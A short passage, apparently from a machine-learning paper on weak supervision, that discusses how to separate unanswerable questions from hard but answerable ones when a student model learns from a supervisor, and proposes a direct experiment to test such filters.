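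One-vs-all detectors, energy scores and a "none of these" class have so far only been suggested for this setting by analogy. The extra class seems the most natural choice for unanswerable questions, but it is known to wrongly take in unusual examples of known classes, which would be more serious here. If an image classifier loses an oddly posed cat this way, it still has other cats to learn from. If the extra class took in most of the hard questions, the student would learn to decline the questions it was supposed to learn to answer.

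Comparing the two models' confidence might reduce that risk. If the supervisor has low confidence and the student has high confidence, the question is probably hard but answerable. If both have low confidence, it may be unanswerable or too hard for either model, and the general limits on outlier detection apply. The experiments above can't show how well any filter separates unanswerable questions from hard ones, because every input in their tasks has a correct label. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly notes that researchers rarely test weak-supervision methods under shifts that may change the supervision itself. A direct test would add unanswerable questions to the pool, count how many unanswerable and how many hard questions each filter rejects, and measure the student's accuracy on the hard questions alone.
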